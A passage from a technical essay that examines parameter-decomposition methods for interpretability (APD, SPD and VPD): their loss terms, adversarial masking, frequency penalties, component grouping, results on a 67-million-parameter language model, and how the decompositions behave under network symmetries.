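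Nobody can measure the importances directly, so SPD trains a very small neural network alongside each subcomponent to predict its importance g_c. The network's only input is the inner product of the layer's input with the subcomponent's read vector V_c. The mask depends smoothly on g_c, so gradients can pass through the mask to the network that predicted g_c.

Besides the faithfulness loss, SPD has three losses. Two of them compare the masked network with the original, first with all L matrices masked at once and then with one masked matrix at a time:

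L_stochastic = (1/S) Σ_s D(f(x, W′(r⁽ˢ⁾)), f(x, W))

L_layerwise = (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D(f(x, W¹, …, W′ˡ(r⁽ˢ⁾), …, Wᴸ), f(x, W)).

S is the number of random draws per training step, and Bushnaq and colleagues find that one is enough. They add the layerwise version because masking every matrix at once makes the training signal noisy. These losses alone would allow an importance of 1 for every subcomponent on every input, since nothing would then change. The remaining loss pushes the importances towards zero:

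L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c^l(x)|^p

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance.

The exponent p is a positive number that one has to choose, like the three coefficients.

A single subcomponent in a linear network shows what the importances end up measuring. Suppose it contributes an amount a to the output, D is the squared difference, p is 1, and β is the price of importance relative to error. A mask m causes an error of a²(1 − m)², which averages a²(1 − g)²/3 over the random masks. Adding the penalty βg and minimising the total gives

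g = 1 − 3β/(2a²),

or zero if this is negative. For a contribution of 1, the importance is 0.85 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 0.6. The contribution is identical in the two cases; only the price is different. So SPD replaces a number of components chosen in advance with a price chosen in advance. I would call that a real improvement if one could ignore the price, but one can't: below a squared contribution of 1.5β, the subcomponent counts as entirely unneeded. What SPD does gain is that different inputs can use different numbers of subcomponents without anyone having to guess how many.

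### Components that cancel

Unneeded components must be removable in every combination. In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues give two counterexamples to the simpler test of removing them all together and checking the output once.

In one case, two components cancel each other out, for example when A adds 3 to an output and B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a single joint test could classify both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the output by 3, so both are needed under the strict rule. That seems right, because the network does run both computations and editing either one would change the output.

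The other counterexample is the lookup table from the previous section, with one invented component θ_x for each training input x and a remainder that restores the sum. Each θ_x has importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input, and the remainder has importance 0 everywhere. Each training input then needs exactly one component, which reproduces the network's output perfectly. But one can build the table from the network's outputs alone, and the table gives no information about inputs outside the training set.

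A network with one weight shows the problem. Let f(x) = 3x, with training inputs 1 and 2. The table has the components θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 3, and a remainder of −3. On the input 1, θ₁ alone gives the correct output 3, and so do all three components together, because θ₂ and the remainder cancel. But θ₁ and θ₂ without the remainder give 6, and θ₁ and the remainder without θ₂ give 0. In every such table, θ_x alone and the full sum give the same output on x, so adding all the other components at once has no effect there, however large their separate effects are. The trick with 99 separately trained expert networks from the previous section fails for the same reason.

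The strict rule also lets us combine explanations of single inputs. If the components in a set S₁ explain the output on x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂, then a network with both sets should still give the right output on both inputs, because x₁ doesn't need the components that S₂ adds, and x₂ doesn't need those that S₁ adds. In the lookup table, combining the two explanations gives 6x, which is wrong for both inputs.

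SPD and VPD apply the rule to rank-one subcomponents, but a mechanism may consist of several. Suppose a mechanism has two subcomponents that cancel on some input. One could remove both together, but not just one, so both count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is stricter than necessary and do not know whether it matters in practice.

### VPD: masks chosen to do the most damage

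Random masks already exclude the lookup table, because its components produce large errors under almost any mixture. They are much less effective against subtler failures. If A and B from the cancelling pair both have importance 0, the error under random masks is 3(r_A − r_B). The squared error averages 1.5 but reaches 9 when one component is fully kept and the other fully removed. If 100 such pairs act on the same output, their random errors mostly offset each other and typically total about 12, but the worst combination of masks gives an error of 300. If a failure requires 20 particular masks to all be below 0.1, a random draw has a one in 10²⁰ chance of producing it.

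This turned out to be a practical problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models without an adversary, they could find masks under which the output was worse than random. VPD therefore adds a loss that looks for the worst masks:

L_adversarial = max_r D(f(x, W), f(x, W′(r))).

The adversary searches for the maximum by gradient ascent. It computes how the difference D changes with each number r_c, moves every r_c in the direction that increases D, clips it to the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. The masks use the same formula as in SPD, so the adversary can't remove any part of a subcomponent with importance 1, but it can remove all or part of each delta component.

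In the linear example above, the worst mask equals g, which triples the error to a²(1 − g)². The best importance is then 1 − β/(2a²). For a contribution of 1, it rises from 0.85 to 0.95 at the smaller β and from 0.1 to 0.7 at the larger one. An adversary therefore makes more subcomponents count as needed at the same β.

| False decomposition | APD's top-k run | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
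| Lookup table | Passes if the attributions select the right entry | Fails | Fails |
| Cancelling pair that counts as unneeded | Passes | Incurs the average error | Incurs the worst error |
| Damage under rare combinations of masks | Passes | Usually passes | Fails if the search finds them |

None of these tests rules out a decomposition in which every input needs every component. Only a small k or the penalty on importance does.

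VPD keeps the random masks as well, partly because training tends to stall early without them. Its full loss is

L_VPD = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_delta,

with the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model. L_frequency discourages subcomponents that many inputs need, and L_delta keeps the delta components small. In place of SPD's layerwise loss, VPD masks a random selection of matrices at each position in the text, anywhere from one to all of them.

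### When the adversary is too strong

A sufficiently powerful adversary can break decompositions that most people would accept. In theoretical models of superposition, each idle circuit adds a little interference. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each move an output up or down by 0.001, at random. The movements largely cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. If an adversary removes every circuit that pushes the output down, about 5,000 upward movements remain, and they add up to about 5. To resist this, the decomposition would have to count a large share of the idle circuits as needed, and its descriptions would no longer be short.

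On a single input, this noise looks the same as the cancelling pairs that the adversary is supposed to catch, because in both cases the contributions cancel when all are present and add up when only some are. It takes many inputs to tell them apart. If A and B cancel on every input, keeping A and removing B causes an error on all of them. Interference changes sign from input to input, so a mask that keeps contributions of the same sign on one input keeps a mix of signs on the next. If the signs are independent and the same set of masks must be used for 100 inputs, the largest typical error in the example falls from 5 to about 0.5.

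Bushnaq and colleagues use this difference when they evaluate a decomposition. The adversary must choose one number r_c for each subcomponent and use it for the whole batch. They justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents for all inputs and want the model to behave normally on everything unrelated to biology. That choice of subcomponents is very unlikely to match the noise on some other input, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that input.

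Training uses a scheme that takes less compute. Each position in the batch has its own numbers r_c, which carry over from one batch to the next and are updated by three steps of gradient ascent per batch. Because the text changes with each batch, the adversary has little opportunity to adapt to a particular input. But training might produce a decomposition that traps this persistent adversary in a poor local optimum, so every evaluation batch starts with fresh numbers and takes more steps.

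Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would realistically carry out, on the inputs they care about. This is sensible advice for someone with a particular edit in mind, but it means that whether a component counts as needed depends partly on the intended use.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

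Bushnaq and colleagues mainly tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they trained on part of The Pile, a large collection of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from up to 512 tokens of context. The decomposition took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents that VPD started with, about 10,000 stayed in use, meaning that their average importance exceeded one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above zero, or 2.1 per cent of those in use. The second layer has only 848 subcomponents in use and needs 19 per position, while the fourth has 3,472 and needs 92. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the second layer.

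To see how well the needed subcomponents account for the model's behaviour, they measured its prediction loss with different parts left out. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The right-hand column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
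|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the delta components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing between 15 equally likely tokens, and 2.94 to choosing between 19. That is a fairly good result for a model running on about 2 per cent of its active subcomponents. It is also slightly harder to achieve than it looks, because VPD does not train for this test. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding the test to the training loss would make near-perfect scores easy to get, without showing that the decomposition had captured more of the computation.

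Still, the loss rises from 2.72 to 2.84 when random masks remove about half of the material classed as unneeded, and to 2.94 when all of it is removed. If this material had no effect, the second, third and fourth rows would be equal. Each unneeded subcomponent may contribute almost nothing on a given input, but together they account for most of the difference between the finished model and the same model an eighth of the way through training.

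The adversarial test is much harsher. It uses KL divergence, which is zero when the masked model's predictions match the original's and grows as the masked model gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The adversary used 128 sequences of 512 tokens each.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
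| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 20 steps, the model still produces text that makes some sense. At 160 and 320 steps, its predictions are far worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary has altered only parts of the model that VPD classifies as unneeded.

Is this just the adversary exploiting noise? I doubt that it can explain everything.

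The same 39,000 or so numbers were used at about 65,000 token positions, so if the noise were independent between positions, the adversary would have very little to exploit. This argument is not conclusive, because noise in real text is not independent and small errors can grow from layer to layer. Still, some of the collapse probably comes from systematic flaws in the decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much higher robustness is possible.

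### Six subcomponents or 150

The choice of masks can completely change the explanation of a single prediction. Given the words "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for new importances on this prompt, keeping only the subcomponents needed to predict "her". They did this once using the importances directly as masks and once with random and adversarial masks.

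| | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But they make "her" much more likely than the full model does, a warning sign that they leave out both the computations that favour other words and whatever suppresses those computations. An adversary that restores some of the missing parts can eliminate the prediction. Pruning with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

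So the six components are sufficient to produce the word, but the model also uses others to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier research that looks for small circuits by masking. However, the search with an adversary also used a lower penalty on importance (0.09 rather than 1.0), which may explain part of the difference between 6 and 150 components.

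### Different answers with the same score

The reconstruction and robustness figures measure how well one decomposition fits the model, but other decompositions may fit too. Several choices remain open even when the scores are good.

The figure of 205 subcomponents per position depends on the coefficient of the importance penalty. With a coefficient of 0.0002, and leaving aside the frequency penalty, a subcomponent counts as needed at a position only if removing it there would add more than roughly 0.0002 to the divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues list this coefficient among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. They suggest that a future method could predict the coefficient at which each subcomponent drops out of the description. This would give descriptions at a range of levels of detail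 instead of just one.

Redundancy creates another ambiguity. In the earlier example, A and B each add 1.5 to z and the output is min(1, z). The output stays at 1 under every permitted mask as long as the two importances add up to at least 2/3. With p = 2, the penalty is lowest when each component has an importance of 1/3. With p = 0.4, it is lowest when either component has an importance of 2/3 and the other has zero. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the best solution changes from an even split to an arbitrary choice between the two components. The final importances would then mark one as needed and the other as irrelevant, even though the network uses A and B in exactly the same way.

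The function that predicts the importances is another source of freedom. Each of SPD's small networks takes a single number as input. VPD uses one transformer that reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position, including later positions in the text. By the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A function of this size could in principle steer the output through its choice of masks, as the six subcomponents for "her" illustrate on a small scale. The adversary limits such steering because it can bring back anything the function has marked as unneeded, but how much it does so depends on how well it searches.

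Even a perfect adversary could not determine how to divide subcomponents that every input needs together. Their importances are all 1, so the adversary cannot vary their masks. The tied splits of the identity matrix in the previous section therefore all pass every test.

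## Keeping components simple and grouping them

Without the simplicity criterion, the whole network could count as a single component and pass every test described so far, even the adversarial one, because there would be nothing to remove. All three methods measure a component's computational machinery only indirectly, through proxies mostly based on matrix rank, and these proxies introduce new choices.

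### APD: a penalty on singular values

Braun and colleagues would ideally have APD minimise the total rank, summed over all layers, of the components that each input needs. Suppose a weight matrix is the 2×2 identity and each input lies along one of the two axes. Each input then needs a total rank of 2 if the whole matrix is a single component, but only 1 if the matrix is split into one component per axis.

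But rank is a whole number, so it provides no gradient to train on. APD uses singular values instead, which are the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition produces. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. APD's simplicity loss raises each one to a power p between 0 and 1:

L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m (λ_c,l,m)^p.

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on the input x and 0 otherwise, and λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of that component's matrix in layer l. For each matrix, the sum over m is the Schatten p-norm raised to the power p. As p approaches 0, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the matrix's rank.

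The exponent has to be below 1. Compare a matrix whose singular values are 1 and 1 with a matrix whose singular values are 2 and 0:

| Exponent | Singular values 1 and 1 | Singular values 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p = 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 |

Only the last row favours the lower-rank matrix. With p = 0.5, the penalty also pushes a singular value of 0.01 towards zero ten times as hard as a singular value of 1, which helps to eliminate small singular values.

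Unlike rank, this penalty depends on the size of the pieces, so rescaling the network changes it. It can also distinguish between splits that have the same total rank. An earlier section split the identity into the slanted pieces (1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) and (1, 1)ᵀ(0, 1). Each has a singular value of √2, so with p = 0.5 their penalties total 2.38, compared with 2 for any perpendicular split. APD therefore favors perpendicular pieces over slanted ones, even when both compute the same thing. This removes some of the ambiguity, but the choice comes from the penalty rather than from what the network computes.

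### Two circuits in one rank-one matrix

SPD has no simplicity loss. Bushnaq and colleagues argued that it didn't need one because each subcomponent has rank one and lies in a single matrix. Less than a year later, they added a simplicity loss for VPD after realising that a single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated circuits.

Two rank-one matrices add up to another rank-one matrix whenever they share a write vector or a read vector. For a shared write vector u,

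u aᵀ + u bᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ.

Suppose the subcomponent u aᵀ belongs to circuit A and u bᵀ to circuit B. If no input uses both circuits, merging the subcomponents leaves the importance penalty unchanged, because an input that uses either circuit needs one subcomponent either way. If some inputs use both, merging lowers the penalty, because those inputs need one subcomponent instead of two. Keeping the circuits separate therefore never gives a lower importance penalty.

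Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. Certain subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the layer's input had a strongly positive inner product with the read vector and another when it was strongly negative. A matrix followed by two ReLU neurons shows how this can happen:

W = (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1).

On the input (1, 0), the neurons receive 1 and −1, so only the first is on. On (0, 1), they receive −1 and 1, so only the second is on. If the two features never occur together, this rank-one matrix performs two separate computations.

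Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a network that runs exactly one of many small circuits on each input, with no interference from the others. Each layer consists of blocks of neurons. The input specifies a pair of blocks, and the data alternate between them from layer to layer while large negative biases keep the other blocks off. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 circuits of rank one fit into layers 21 neurons wide.

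Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so the eight matrices in each group sum to a single rank-one matrix. Each input then needs only one subcomponent, whether the decomposition has eight subcomponents or 64. The importance penalty therefore does not favor using more than eight, even though each of the eight mixes eight different circuits.

### VPD: a higher price for common subcomponents

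VPD's answer is to charge more for subcomponents that many inputs need. For a batch of B sequences with T tokens each, let n_c be the sum of a subcomponent's importances, each raised to the power p:

n_c = Σ_b Σ_t |g_c(b, t)|^p

L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_l Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c).

When all importances are 0 or 1, n_c is the number of token positions that need the subcomponent. In the same notation, the importance penalty is (1/BT) Σ n_c, so the frequency penalty multiplies each term of this sum by a slowly growing factor.

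VPD trained on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. If the 64 circuits in the ping-pong network were equally common, each of the eight merged subcomponents would be used at 4,096 positions, and the frequency penalty would be 12.0 per position. With 64 separate subcomponents, each used at 512 positions, the frequency penalty would be 9.0. The importance penalty is 1 in both cases, so only the frequency penalty favours the separate circuits.

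Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the logarithm by asking how precisely one has to write down a subcomponent:

1. Storing its entries with b bits each leaves a rounding error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ.
2. Suppose an error of size δ raises the divergence from the original output by an amount proportional to δ^q at every position that needs the subcomponent, and has no effect elsewhere.
3. Over n such positions, the total damage is proportional to n · 2^(−qb). To keep it below a fixed limit, b has to grow as (1/q) log₂ n.
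4. If the explanation of each position includes the subcomponents it needs, this one appears n times. Its total length then includes a term proportional to n log₂ n.

With q = 2, a subcomponent that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit per entry. The argument assumes that errors do equal damage in every subcomponent and at every position that needs that subcomponent, which is almost certainly untrue of a real network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. They report that too low a coefficient tends to give fewer subcomponents, whose roles are more mixed.

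The penalty has a large effect on which subcomponents count as needed. With the coefficients given earlier for the language model, the importance and frequency penalties together set an average price for each position that needs a subcomponent:

| Positions that need it | Factor log₂(1 + n) | Price per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32,768 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 64 | 9 | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 8 | 12 | 0.0014 |
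| All | 15 | 0.0017 |

A contribution large enough to count in a rare subcomponent may therefore be too small to count in a common one. At the end of training, the importance term plus half the frequency term came to 1,102 per position. A typical position needed about 205 subcomponents, and no importance exceeds 1, so the importance term can account for at most about 205 of this. The frequency penalty seems to have supplied the rest, roughly four fifths of the total.

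The penalty on a subcomponent also depends on the batch size. Doubling the number of positions in a batch doubles every n_c, which adds about 1 to the logarithm for all but the rarest subcomponents and raises their penalty by 0.0001. Lowering the importance coefficient can compensate for this, but changing the batch size merely to fit a different computer will also change the decomposition slightly.

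Nor does the frequency penalty always settle how to separate two circuits. For the matrix W above, one could give each input feature its own piece, or each neuron:

W = (1, −1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, −1)ᵀ(0, −1)

W = (1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + (0, 1)ᵀ(−1, 1).

If each input contains one of the two features, and both are equally common, then in either split every input needs one piece and each piece is needed for half the inputs. In the split by neurons, the unneeded piece sends a negative number to its neuron, which stays off whether or not we remove the piece. All of VPD's losses are therefore the same for the two splits.

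It is harder to say when a subcomponent should be split at all. Suppose one writes the same "animal" direction whenever the text mentions a cat or a dog, and the layer represents cats and dogs in perpendicular directions. One might prefer to call this a single mechanism with two kinds of input. But splitting it into a cat piece and a dog piece lowers the frequency penalty just as much as splitting two unrelated circuits would, because the penalty depends only on how often each piece is needed. Mechanistic faithfulness limits such splitting to some extent, as it does for the identity matrix.

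It isn't clear how often VPD's final subcomponents still mix two roles. When Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, they warned it that positive and negative activations could correspond to two distinct roles.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism that spans several layers has to be a group of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks where the right groups were known in advance, and left developing a grouping algorithm to later work. VPD has one, which runs after training.

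The algorithm first rounds the importances, counting anything above 0.01 as 1 and the rest as 0. It treats a group as needed at a position if at least one of its members is. For k groups, the cost of the description has the same form as the earlier count of bits per input:

L_MDL = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where s_i is the number of positions that need group i and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it.

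Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by considering two people who need different information. Someone studying the whole dataset gets the full list of components once, and from then on needs only log₂ k bits to identify each component in use. Someone studying a single input has no such list and must receive the matrices themselves, so the description gets longer as r_i increases. The setting α sets how many bits of identification count as much as one rank-one matrix.

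The merging works as follows:

1. Start with every subcomponent in a group of its own.
2. Calculate how merging each pair of groups would change the cost, and rank the pairs from best to worst.
3. Pick a pair at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−0.2J), where J is 0 for the best pair, 1 for the next, and so on. Merge that pair.
4. Repeat until only one group is left, then return to the stage at which further merging began to raise the cost.

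At each step, the best pair has about an 18 per cent chance of being chosen, and the top five together have a 63 per cent chance. The randomness helps the algorithm avoid dead ends, but it can also make two runs on the same subcomponents produce different groups.

### How α determines the number of components

Take two subcomponents that are each needed at s positions, and let co be the share of those positions that they have in common. While they are separate, they cost 2s(log₂ k + α). After merging, the group has two members and is needed at (2 − co)s positions, so it costs (2 − co)s(log₂ k + 2α), if we ignore the slight fall in k. Merging is cheaper when

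α < co/(1 − co) · log₂(k)/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the same threshold. (Their formula for the merge step uses a symbol that they define as the number of positions needing both groups. The threshold follows only if it stands for the positions needing either.)

For k = 10,000, log₂(k)/2 is 6.64:

| Co-occurrence | Merge if α is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 6.64 |
| 0.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.99 | 658 |

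Suppose A and B have a co-occurrence of 0.9, C and D have a co-occurrence of 0.5, and neither A nor B ever occurs with C or D. With the same network and data, these four subcomponents form two components at α = 5. At α = 20 they form three, because C and D stay separate, and at α = 100 they form four.

The grouping depends heavily on α. At α = 0, putting everything into one group gives a description length of zero, since log₂ 1 = 0, so the whole network becomes a single component again. At the other extreme, α could be set to the number of bits needed to send a subcomponent's weights. A subcomponent of one of the language model's larger matrices has 3,840 numbers, or 61,440 bits at 16 bits each. With α = 61,440, two subcomponents would merge only if their co-occurrence were above about 0.9999.

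Subcomponents that are always needed together merge at any α, because co/(1 − co) grows without limit as co approaches 1. The tied pieces of the identity matrix would therefore end up in one group. Grouping can resolve an ambiguity that the training losses leave open, but it does so reliably only when the pieces almost always occur together.

The simple threshold does not account for a problem with rare subcomponents. Every merge shortens the list of groups, so identifying each of the other groups takes slightly fewer bits. With 10,000 groups, this saves about 1.44 bits for every position that needs a group of average frequency. For two subcomponents a tenth as common as average, the saving exceeds the bits added by merging whenever α is below about 7.2, even if no position ever needs both. Under this formula, a low α could therefore produce groups of unrelated rare subcomponents.

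The algorithm also counts subcomponents as co-occurring only when they are needed at the same position in the text. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. It may need its query subcomponents at one position and its key subcomponents at another, so they can have a co-occurrence of zero even though they belong to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say they did not tune α very carefully. They rarely used the groups in their own analyses, because they found most subcomponents interpretable individually.

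### Short weights and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The frequency penalty fixes one known failure of rank, and they expect there may be others.

A matrix's rank can be a poor measure of how complex a computation it supports, and examples are easy to construct. A rank-one matrix can send a single number t to 3,072 ReLU neurons with different weights and biases, and a weighted sum of their outputs can be a function of t with as many as 3,072 bends. The identity matrix on 768 coordinates has rank 768 but returns its input unchanged.

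A short list of the weights in use also leaves out what happens at the nonlinearities, which is one reason it is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. If many subcomponents feed the same neuron, we may have to consider them all together to predict its output, even if each one is simple.

Bushnaq and colleagues roughly checked how often this happens. They scored each pair of subcomponents feeding the same layer of neurons by multiplying how much the two connect to the same neurons by how often both are needed with large activations at the same positions. In the first layer, most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent scores with itself. Many of the high-scoring pairs were members of the same group, and others included one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything.

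This is mildly encouraging, but the scores within groups are high partly because the algorithm groups subcomponents that are needed at the same positions. The measure also doesn't capture whether an interaction affects the model's output. The second layer had unusually many strong interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as another possible sign that its decomposition went wrong.

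## What happens to the components when the network is rewritten

Suppose two people decompose the same network, but one of them first rescales its neurons in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged. Both should ideally find the same components, written in different coordinates. In the terms of the first section, the decomposition should be equivariant. A short calculation shows how far this holds for the most common symmetries.

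### Linear symmetries

Let a symmetry act on the weight vector as a linear map T, so that f(Tθ, x) = f(θ, x) for every weight vector θ and every input x. Reordering neurons, rescaling them, changing coordinates inside an attention head and rotating the residual stream all work this way. If the components P_c sum to the trained weights θ, then:

1. The rewritten components sum to the rewritten weights, because Σ_c T P_c = T(Σ_c P_c) = Tθ.
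2. Masking and rewriting can happen in either order, because Σ_c m_c T P_c = T(Σ_c m_c P_c) for any masks m_c.
3. The output under every mask is therefore the same as before: f(T(Σ_c m_c P_c), x) = f(Σ_c m_c P_c, x).

Step 3 applies the symmetry to masked weights, so it has to hold for all weight settings, not only the trained one.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, the component for neuron 1 has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. Halving both gives the output 0.5 · ReLU(x₁). After rescaling by 10, the weights are 20 and 0.1, and halving them gives 0.05 · ReLU(10x₁), which is the same function.

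VPD uses different masks at different positions in a text, so one run of the network uses several sets of weights. The argument still works because the rewriting multiplies the weights at every position by the same matrices. In an attention head, M acts on the query at one position and M⁻ᵀ on the key at another, and the two cancel.

Rewriting the network leaves every masked output unchanged, so each component is as necessary for a given input as it was before. The components' ranks also stay the same, because all these symmetries multiply the weight matrices by invertible matrices.

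APD's gradient attributions also stay the same. At x₁ = 1, the gradient of the first output is 1 for neuron 1's incoming weight and 2 for its outgoing weight, so the component's attribution is 1 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 4. In the rescaled network, the gradients are 0.1 and 20, so the attribution is 0.1 · 20 + 20 · 0.1 = 4. Removing the component lowers the output by only 2, half the attribution, because the attribution counts the neuron once for each of its two weights. In general, the component is multiplied by T and the gradient by T⁻ᵀ, so their inner product doesn't change.

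Edits to the weights can be translated in the same way. In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent in the third layer of their language model so that it would complete emoticons with the letter "o", as a surprised face. They replaced the subcomponent's write vector with a multiple of the direction for "o" in the model's output matrix. In a copy of the model with a rotated residual stream, the same edit would use the rotated direction. The strength of the edit is harder to specify, because its effect also depends on the length of the read vector, which is arbitrary. They also had to give the new write vector a minus sign, because this subcomponent happens to have negative activations on emoticons.

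Rewriting the components along with the network does not make a decomposition correct. A rewritten lookup table is still a lookup table and fails the same tests. A method run on the rewritten network may also fail to find the components T P_c, depending on whether its losses are as low for them as they were for the original components.

### Which losses stay the same

| Loss or penalty | Used in | Reordering or rotation | Rescaling |
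|---|---|---|---|
| Output error under any masks | All three methods | Same | Same |
| Importance penalty | SPD, VPD | Same | Same |
| Frequency penalty | VPD | Same | Same |
| Description length for grouping | VPD | Same | Same |
| Error in hidden activations | Some APD experiments | Same | Changes |
| Squared weight error | All three methods | Same | Changes |
| Schatten penalty | APD | Same | Changes |

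The terms in the first four rows depend only on outputs, importances and counts. The terms in the last three rows measure lengths, which change under rescaling but not under reordering or rotation.

Rescaling a neuron changes the squared weight error, which VPD applies to its delta components. If the subcomponents are off by 0.1 on each of neuron 1's two weights, the squared errors add up to 0.02. After rescaling by 10, the same subcomponents are off by 1 on the incoming weight and 0.01 on the outgoing weight, and the squared errors add up to 1.0001. The loss is about 50 times larger, although the missing part has exactly the same effect on the output.

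The Schatten penalty changes as well. With the exponent p = 0.5, the penalty on the component for neuron 1 is √2 + √1 = 2.41 in the original network and √20 + √0.1 = 4.79 in the rescaled one. Rescaling can also change which split has the lowest penalty, and then the components themselves change, not just their coordinates. Suppose every input needs the whole of a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which feeds two ReLU neurons. Singular value decomposition gives the lowest penalty of any split of this matrix into rank-one pieces. The read vector of the larger piece lies 32 degrees from the first input axis. The angle falls to 0.6 degrees if we rescale the first neuron by 10, and rises to 45 degrees if we rescale it by 1/10 instead.

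This matters more because a trained neuron's scale mostly reflects how training began, rather than the neuron's role. When gradient descent takes very small steps, a ReLU neuron's squared incoming weight minus its squared outgoing weight stays constant. For neuron 1 this difference is 2² − 1² = 3. If the difference had started at 399.99, training could have reached the same function with weights of 20 and 0.1. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights, instead pulls the incoming and outgoing weights towards equal size.

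Rescaling every neuron before the decomposition, so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, would remove the dependence. Neuron 1's incoming and outgoing weights would then both be √2, whichever version of the network one started with.

VPD's language model is less exposed to the problem than a ReLU network because its neurons use GELU, which has no rescaling symmetry. It is still possible to rescale weights inside the attention heads and to choose whether to fold the normalisation gains into the weight matrices. However, the squared weight error, multiplied by its coefficient of ten million, contributed about 24 of VPD's total loss of 24.62 at the end of training. A large loss term doesn't necessarily affect the components strongly, though, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that the results are not very sensitive to this coefficient. They recommend raising it until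 the subcomponents alone reproduce the model almost perfectly, and say that it is safe to go considerably higher.

### The importance function and the optimiser

The importance penalty stays the same only if the function that predicts the importances can output the same values for the rewritten network. In SPD it can, because each small importance network takes as input the inner product of the read vector and the layer's input, and the rewriting changes these two in ways that cancel. For example, at x₁ = 1, neuron 1 outputs 2 in the original network and the next matrix multiplies it by 1. In the rescaled network, neuron 1 outputs 20 and the next matrix multiplies it by 0.1, so the product is still 2.

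VPD's importance function takes the activations themselves, after dividing the input to each matrix by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves this size, so the function's first layer could undo the rotation exactly, but it could not undo a rescaling of individual coordinates. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of the activation vectors (1, 1) and (1, 7) by 10 changes its normalised value from 1 to 1.41 in the first vector and from 0.2 to 1.16 in the second, so no fixed factor can reverse the change. In the language model, this affects only the inputs to the output matrices of the attention heads, which are 3,072 of the 27,648 numbers that the function receives. A large transformer could probably learn to compensate, but only by learning a different function.

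The optimiser depends on the coordinates more than the losses do. Plain gradient descent moves the components along the negative gradient, which in the rewritten network is T⁻ᵀ times the old one. For the two runs to match, each step would have to be T times the old one. The two factors are equal only if T preserves lengths.

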